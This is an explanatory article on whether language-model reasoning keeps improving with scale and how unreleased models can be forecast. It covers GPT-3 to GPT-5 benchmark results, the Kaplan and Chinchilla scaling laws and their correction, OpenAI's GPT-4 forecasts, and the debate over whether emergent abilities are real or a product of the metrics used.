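# Will reasoning gains continue as language models scale, and how can unreleased models be forecast?

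## What improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI described one called GPT-3. Readers had trouble telling its news articles from those written by people, but it did about as well as guessing on college chemistry questions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did well on many exams for university credit or a professional licence. Between the two, developers improved their models mostly by training them with more computation. This history raises the questions of whether reasoning will keep improving as models grow, and whether anyone can predict what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained or released it.

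### Training and testing a language model

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the model gives more probability to each next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model.

The standard measure of success at this is the loss, or log-perplexity: the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Count each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5, and finally gives "chocolate" 0.02. (These probabilities are invented.) Then

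$$\text{loss} = \frac{-\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 - \ln 0.02}{3} = \frac{2.30 + 0.69 + 3.91}{3} \approx 2.30$$

A better model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.04, lowering the loss on this sentence to about 2.07. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Developers average the loss over a large body of text kept out of training. Raschka notes that this number measures next-token prediction, not success at any task.

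Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Their loss followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in training compute cut the loss by roughly the same proportion. Earlier researchers had seen the same curve in smaller models, and the GPT-3 results extended it by two more orders of magnitude with hardly any deviation.

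Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-4 further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kinds of answer human raters prefer.

Results also depend on how the tester puts the question. Zero-shot testing gives the model only an instruction. Few-shot testing puts several solved examples before the question (five in "5-shot" testing), without changing any parameters. If the examples include working, a large model will usually write out its own working too. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named this technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing a solved example that contained only an answer, but when the solved example included the steps,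 it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. General reasoning can be defined as the ability to solve unfamiliar, multi-step problems across many subjects. No single benchmark measures all of this. MMLU covers 57 subjects, but a model can answer many of its questions from memory. GSM8K problems take several steps but involve only school arithmetic.

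### The scores

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and reported how the original GPT-3 did on it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scores for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5, the generation between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The last row draws on *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024), which recalculated where GPT-4 ranks among people who take the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers.

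| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 43.9% (5-shot) | 70.0% (5-shot) | 86.4% (5-shot) |
| GSM8K | No few-shot score in the original papers. A 6-billion-parameter version got 20.6% after fine-tuning, with a calculator | 57.1% (5-shot) | 92.0% (5-shot, chain of thought) |
| Uniform Bar Exam, simulated | No score | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
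| Bar exam percentile, re-estimated by Martínez | No estimate | No estimate | About 68th among July candidates, 62nd among first-timers, 48th among those who passed |

MMLU is the only row in the table with comparable scores for all three models. Random guessing gets 25%, and the crowd workers whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited online got 34.5%. They roughly estimated that experts would get 89.8%, each in their own subject. In under three years, OpenAI's models went from scoring a little above the crowd workers to a little below the experts. GPT-3 did worst on questions that required following a procedure, and nine of its ten weakest subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could correctly complete a description of the order of operations, but it gave 3 as the answer to "(1 + 1) × 2 =".

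The bar exam result got the most publicity and has held up least well. OpenAI gave no source for the 90th percentile figure. Martínez found that it roughly matches score charts for the February sitting in Illinois, where most candidates are people who failed in July. The same score is near the 68th percentile among July candidates and near the 48th among people who passed (a table in the same paper has 45th). On the essays alone, GPT-4 scored around the 15th percentile of those who passed. These corrections lower GPT-4's ranking but don't change the rise in raw score from 213 to 298. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice half of that score but raises several doubts about how the essays, which make up the other half, were marked.

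Gains on other tests were broad but uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 earned the second-highest grade in Advanced Placement calculus, an American school exam that can earn university credit, where GPT-3.5 had earned the lowest. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, the score rose from about the 25th to the 80th percentile. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on GRE writing or on two Advanced Placement English exams, and it scored slightly worse on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition (30 out of 150 against 36).

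### How much of the gain was scale?

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates the compute at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels the estimate low-precision. The usual figure for GPT-3 is $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which *GPT-4 Predictions*, an attempt to forecast GPT-4 before its release, cites from Epoch's dataset. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives almost exactly the same number. By these figures, GPT-4 took about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3.

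The improvements in the table can't be attributed to the 67-fold increase in compute alone, because nearly everything else also changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The closest thing to a test that changes only compute is a comparison within the GPT-3 family, since OpenAI trained all the sizes on the same number of tokens. On MMLU, the second-largest version that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, which they took to have 13 billion parameters, scored 26.0%. The 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%, so scale on its own clearly improved performance within that family.

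Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 was trained on filtered web pages, two collections of books, English Wikipedia, and pages that people had linked to online. They list no separate dataset of computer code. For GPT-4, OpenAI mentions only public and licensed data, so outsiders cannot tell how much code it contained or how much that helped. OpenAI says it included part of the GSM8K training set, and problems from a harder mathematics benchmark called MATH, in GPT-4's pretraining data. It checked that the GSM8K test questions were not included, but still advises treating GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K as something between a true few-shot result and the result of tuning a model for that benchmark.

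Prompting also changed. OpenAI lists GPT-4's GSM8K score as 5-shot with chain of thought and GPT-3.5's as plain 5-shot. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled GSM8K scores for the largest GPT and PaLM models (PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters). When they had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or write the reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning, so the written steps were contributing to the gain. But the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than without it. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of prompting and scale, because the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depends on model size.

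The evidence on post-training is mixed. The original GPT-3 had none, while the "GPT-3" that Wei and colleagues tested was a later version they presumed was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Extra training of this general kind can matter a lot. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU, five points above a GPT-3 about sixteen times its size. But GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exams before training with human feedback (RLHF) and 74.0% after. Scores on some individual exams rose or fell by ten points or more, and the comparison leaves out free-response questions, including essays. Still, RLHF looks like a poor explanation for GPT-4's exam results in particular.

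A failed extrapolation gives some idea of how much changes other than model size mattered. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on GSM8K and extended the trend. In what they called a naive calculation, they estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. GPT-4 passed 80% less than a year and a half later, and with only 67 times GPT-3's compute, it cannot have been anywhere near that large. The same paper contained a hint of why the extrapolation failed. Training a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of 100 attempted solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Both scale and other changes contributed to the gains between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but only OpenAI is in a position to work out the proportions.

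### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Epoch AI asked whether it improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Few benchmarks can measure all three models, because later models had nearly maxed out the ones on which GPT-3 scored respectably. By 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU. Epoch therefore used different benchmarks for each step, choosing ones that AI researchers cited widely between the two releases, especially ones on which the earlier model had struggled. It counted the percentage points gained and found large improvements in both steps.

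This method suits Epoch's aim of capturing what it calls "perceived progress", but it is weaker as a measurement. A benchmark that the old model failed leaves the new one plenty of room to improve, so selecting such benchmarks partly builds in large gains for both steps. Epoch calls the approach naive and notes that going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%. It also had to use later and probably better versions of GPT-4 on three of the benchmarks, which if anything understates the second step.

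A measure that isn't capped at 100% is more informative. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. About 34 months separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, and about 29 separated GPT-4 from GPT-5, so the time horizon doubled every six to seven months over both periods.

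Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, which it marks as speculative, is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, only about three times its figure for GPT-4. If that is even roughly right, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was comparable to the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but took a far smaller increase in training compute. Much of the later gain presumably came from reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out its working. Releases had also become more frequent. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks, for roughly a year, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for much more than three months. Someone who used each new model would therefore have seen the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in small steps.

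Whether scaling will continue to work is three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether loss will keep falling as developers add compute. It did up to GPT-3, and OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. The second is whether reasoning will keep improving, from whatever source, which could happen even if pretraining stalled. The third is whether anyone can foresee a particular ability, and a smooth loss curve may be little help with that. The three smaller GPT-3 models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MMLU scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, with no sign that the next model would score 43.9%.

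## How was GPT-4's performance predicted before it was trained?

A training run the size of GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to predict roughly how it would turn out. It trained much smaller models in the same way and extended the trend with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss or score to its compute, size or data. OpenAI published two such forecasts, one of GPT-4's final loss and one of its success on a set of programming problems, and reported that both came close. The formulas behind these forecasts date from 2020.

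### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found a power law for each of three quantities: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the training compute $C$. Each law applies when the other two quantities aren't holding the model back:

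$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are fitted constants. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. By comparison, changing the network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth changed by a factor of 40. These trends look like straight lines on logarithmic axes, but they flatten out on ordinary axes, as Wolfe points out in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*.

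These formulas can't hold at every scale, because they let the loss fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and they calculated that their own laws would start to contradict each other at about $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction. That is less than three times GPT-3's compute. Even the top of the range is below Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so a forecast of GPT-4 needed a formula that levels off above zero.

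Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should use most additional compute to make models bigger. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many training tokens. GPT-3 fit this pattern, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Each should increase about 3.2 times when compute increases tenfold.

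Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of data. A model partway through a long schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than if the developer had planned to stop there. Using these mid-schedule losses made short runs look less effective than they are, which contributed to the advice to favour model size over data. Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, because they saw that the trend bends slightly with scale.

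DeepMind researchers tested their conclusion against Gopher, an earlier model from the lab with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects.

One of their three methods was to fit a single formula to all the runs:

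$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is again the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited training. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. After "I really like", many words are possible, and even an ideal predictor can only give each the right probability. In theory $E$ equals the entropy of the text, a measure of this unpredictability, but researchers estimate it by finding the constant that makes the curve fit best. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated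 the irreducible loss for images and video, but could not get a meaningful estimate for language even with results from GPT-3.

### What ten times the compute buys

The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla itself they give

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

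Now suppose DeepMind had ten times the compute and multiplied both model size and data by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The two shrinking terms become 0.0564 and 0.1182, and the loss falls by 0.072, or just under 4%, to 1.865. This means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises by about 7%.

These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a DeepMind chart, then fitted the formula again. The published version fitted the recovered data badly, for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early because the DeepMind team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of the team's lead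 authors confirmed. The early stop also explained some implausibly narrow error bars, which the replicators calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ and $\alpha$ | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| $B$ and $\beta$ | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Calculated loss for Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
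| Calculated loss with ten times the compute | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| Gain | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| Chinchilla's distance from the floor | 0.247 | 0.157 |

The correction lowers the predicted gain from a tenfold increase in compute by about a quarter, and the predicted total improvement still available to a model like Chinchilla by more than a third. Both sets of constants are supposed to describe the same experiments, so estimates of how much improvement remains before the floor deserve a lot of caution.

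Oddly enough, the correction makes DeepMind's main conclusion stronger. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, and for a fixed amount of it the formula gives the lowest loss when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With the corrected constants, the two sides come to 0.028 and 0.027 for Chinchilla, so its balance of size and data was close to ideal. With the published constants, they come to 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that DeepMind should have used a smaller model and more data. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

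### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI used a simpler formula for GPT-4, with compute as the only input:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $c$ is the irreducible loss, $a$ sets the size of the reducible part, and $b$ is negative, so this part shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the three constants to models it had trained with the same methods, using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right, the largest of these used no more than about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than 1% of GPT-3's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results.

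OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. An OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a later model, called this codebase "a very good held out" test because it isn't publicly available. Public text is riskier because the training data may contain copies or near-copies of it, and a model that had memorised them would look better than it is.

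OpenAI says that the fit predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy". It gives no figure for the error, only a chart showing GPT-4's result on the fitted line. Extrapolating across four orders of magnitude in compute is still impressive, but it's hard to tell from the loss on internal code what a user could do with the model.

### The forecast of coding ability

OpenAI therefore made a separate forecast for HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short functions in the programming language Python. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. For a set of problems $P$, OpenAI found roughly this relationship:

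$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left side is the average, over the problems, of the negative log of the pass rate. It is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. On the right, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to Chinchilla's). If a small model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the left side is 4.61. With an invented value of 0.1 for $k$, a thousand times the compute would halve the left side to 2.31, a pass rate of about 10%. Because of the logarithm, an improvement that might look sudden in the pass rate appears as steady progress on a curve.

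But this only works if the small models sometimes succeed. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and a very low one takes many attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty groups based on how the smaller models had done. The fit used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before training started.

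OpenAI shows results only for the third-easiest group of problems, where it calls its predictions very accurate. It says its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. As with the loss, OpenAI does not give a figure for the prediction error.

This was a real forecast of an ability, but it covered only average log pass rates within groups of problems. OpenAI reports no advance prediction of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score of 67%, or of its results on MMLU or the bar exam. The forecast also excluded problems that small models never solve, which is where an emergent ability would appear. An emergent ability is one that is near chance level in smaller models and well above it in larger ones. Later researchers have tried other ways of predicting benchmark scores.

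### Hindsight neglect

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smoothly falling loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. OpenAI gives an example in its GPT-4 report from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes.

In the task, called hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. On average such a bet loses $46.70, so the right answer is no, even though he won. Before this question, the model sees ten solved examples. Their answers are all correct, but every good bet in them won and every bad bet lost. A model can therefore learn the wrong rule, that taking a bet was right if it won.

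Small models answered roughly at random. From about $10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute, accuracy fell below chance, and in the DeepMind and Anthropic models it kept falling with scale. GPT-4 did well, though anyone extrapolating from this trend would have expected it to do very badly.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) speculate in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* that small models can neither follow the easy, misleading rule nor work out whether the bet was good. In their account, medium-sized models learn the misleading rule and do worse than guessing, while large models can ignore it and work out the right answer. GPT-4 isn't the only model to show this reversal. Wei, Kim and colleagues had already found it in PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute, on six of the eleven prize-winning tasks, including this one. Performance on four of the other five tasks still got worse with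 scale.

A forecaster might have guessed from the PaLM results that GPT-4 would recover too, but could not have guessed it from small models alone. By Epoch AI's estimate, a thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so models of the size OpenAI used for its forecasts would have shown random answers or the start of the decline. Scale may not fully explain the recovery, though, because McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether the GPT-4 that OpenAI tested had already been trained with human feedback.

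### When a loss curve can be extended

OpenAI's loss forecast worked because the company kept almost everything except scale the same. A formula with compute as its only input assumes that the developer divides compute between model size and data by the same rule in every run. For example, with the corrected constants, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. That difference is about half the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute, and it comes almost entirely from dividing the same compute differently between size and data. The learning-rate schedule needs similar care, as the dispute with Kaplan and colleagues showed.

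The training data also has to be of the same kind in the small runs and the large one, though the test text can differ. Kaplan and colleagues found that testing on another kind of text raised the loss by a roughly constant amount and left the trend intact, which is presumably why a test on internal code worked. But if a developer changes the mix of training text between the small runs and the large one, the curve from the small runs no longer applies, and changing how text is split into tokens alters the curve's constants. Hoffmann and colleagues got similar results when they trained on web pages and on computer code, but say this should hold only while the model sees each piece of text no more than once.

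Even with everything else fixed, predictions become less accurate as they extend further beyond the training runs used to fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues found that projections from their smallest models differed from those from their largest. *Skaling* (2026) tested the standard Chinchilla formula and found that its error was three to seven times larger far outside the range of the fitted runs than inside it.

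Since GPT-4, the hardest condition to meet has been keeping the training method the same. These formulas describe how well a base model predicts text, and they contain no term for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used less total compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster using only training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5.

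## Why can an ability jump while the loss falls smoothly?

Pretraining loss averages a model's errors over many tokens, while a benchmark score counts the questions the model gets entirely right. As models grow, the loss can fall smoothly while the score jumps, as GPT-3's did on MMLU. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such jumps happen inside the models or come from the way testers score them.

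### The claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of emergent abilities and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models.

One example is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP (13 billion parameters). LaMDA, a family of Google models, improved sharply at about $10^{23}$ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

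Another is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was at fault and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. But the largest PaLM model, trained with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3, so more scale was enough.

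Wei, Tay and colleagues recognized that the same ability can appear at different scales in different models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason. They also found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat, an observation that became central to the dispute.

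### The mirage reply

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. If a model's loss on a token is $\ell$, it gives the right token a probability of $p = e^{-\ell}$. When an answer needs $K$ tokens and the tester accepts only a perfect match, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{K}$$

provided that mistakes on different tokens are independent. The same arithmetic applies to reasoning steps. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it:

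| Success per step | Loss per step | Average steps right | All ten right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

As a model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 99% on a ten-step task, the average number of correct steps rises steadily from 5 to 9.9, but the share of tasks it finishes stays near zero until it gets most steps right, then climbs steeply. Small test sets make the climb look more abrupt. At 50% per step, the model finishes about one task in a thousand, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 tasks.

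Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement became smooth. Token edit distance is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. When they added more test problems, even the smallest model beat chance on exact-match accuracy.

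For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. Over 92% of these appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model puts the most probability on the right option and none otherwise. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also created jumps on purpose. Small networks got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters as they grew, but their scores jumped if they earned credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

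Rescoring is the best of this evidence because it changed only how the models' answers were scored. Still, results from four model sizes can't rule out a sharp bend between those sizes. The 92% figure is harder to interpret because it depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics.

### Where independence fails

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't independent. Mistakes cluster because some problems are harder than others. If a model gets every step right on half the problems and 80% of steps right on the other half, it averages 90% per step. But it finishes about 55% of ten-step tasks, compared with the 35% the formula gives.

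*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) adds that a model's accuracy per step changes over the course of a long task, and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. A fall in accuracy makes long tasks harder than the formula implies, and self-correction makes them easier. The paper nevertheless gets a useful result out of the simple version. A model with success rate $p$ per step completes a fraction $s$ of tasks that are

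$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps long. At 99% per step, it completes half of all tasks with 69 steps. At 99.9%, the length is 693. On a test of single steps, that gain of 0.9 percentage points would look like a plateau, though it multiplies the length of task the model can manage by ten.

### Multiple-choice questions

Compounding mistakes can't explain a jump on a test where each answer is a single choice. Wei, Tay and colleagues had already noted that many of their examples were of this kind, including Word in Context. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looks for the cause across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

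On a multiple-choice question, a language model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary, most of which aren't among the options. The tester takes the probabilities of the listed options, rescales them to add up to one, and counts the largest as the model's answer. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option 40% gets the question right if each of three wrong options has 20%, but gets it wrong if one of them has 55%.

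Scaling can even make a model switch to a wrong answer while its loss on the right answer falls. In an invented example, a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1.5%, with nearly all the rest going to words that aren't options. A larger model gives the two options 4% and 5%. The loss on the right option falls from 3.91 to 3.22, but the larger model picks the wrong one. Something like this must have happened on the hindsight neglect task, where accuracy dropped below chance as models grew.

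Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute within a model family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the probability was rescaled to cover only the listed options. The correlation was weaker still for accuracy.

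Switching to the Brier score didn't restore it, because that score also depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 paper, which has the same lead author and used the Brier score to make jumps disappear, because a smooth curve can still be hard to predict from the loss.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to beating the right answer, so the effects don't cancel out. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. These probabilities tend to rise with the right answer's, which gives some hope of predicting them, but they vary by orders of magnitude for any given probability of the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extrapolate them well enough.

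### Loss thresholds

Other work plots abilities against the loss itself. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve benchmarks, regardless of their size or amount of training.

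On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese version of GSM8K and a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Below that threshold, they climbed gradually rather than jumping.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues checked whether smoother metrics would remove the bend. The probability of the right option showed the same pattern. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options 25%:

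$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.75$$

A model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its wrong guesses. This weakens the LaMDA test in the mirage paper, since a smoothly improving Brier score may not mean the model is getting better at the task. Du and colleagues didn't run the same check on GSM8K, where compounding mistakes could explain the flat part of the curve.

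If a forecaster knew the loss threshold for an ability, a scaling law would give the compute needed to reach it. But the forecaster can't locate the threshold using only models whose loss is still above it. A threshold of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other developers' models, because the loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relationship between pretraining loss and loss on test tasks depends mostly on the training data and very little on the model's architecture.

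Even with the same data, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better model. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups of models, some did worse than models with higher loss.

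### What the average hides

Part of the reason is that the loss counts every token equally. *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, a set of slides by Wei, the lead author of the emergence paper, treats overall next-word accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracies on millions of small tasks, such as grammar, translation and arithmetic. In his illustration, mathematics has a weight of 0.0001, so a model that went from getting all the mathematics wrong to getting it all right would raise its overall accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

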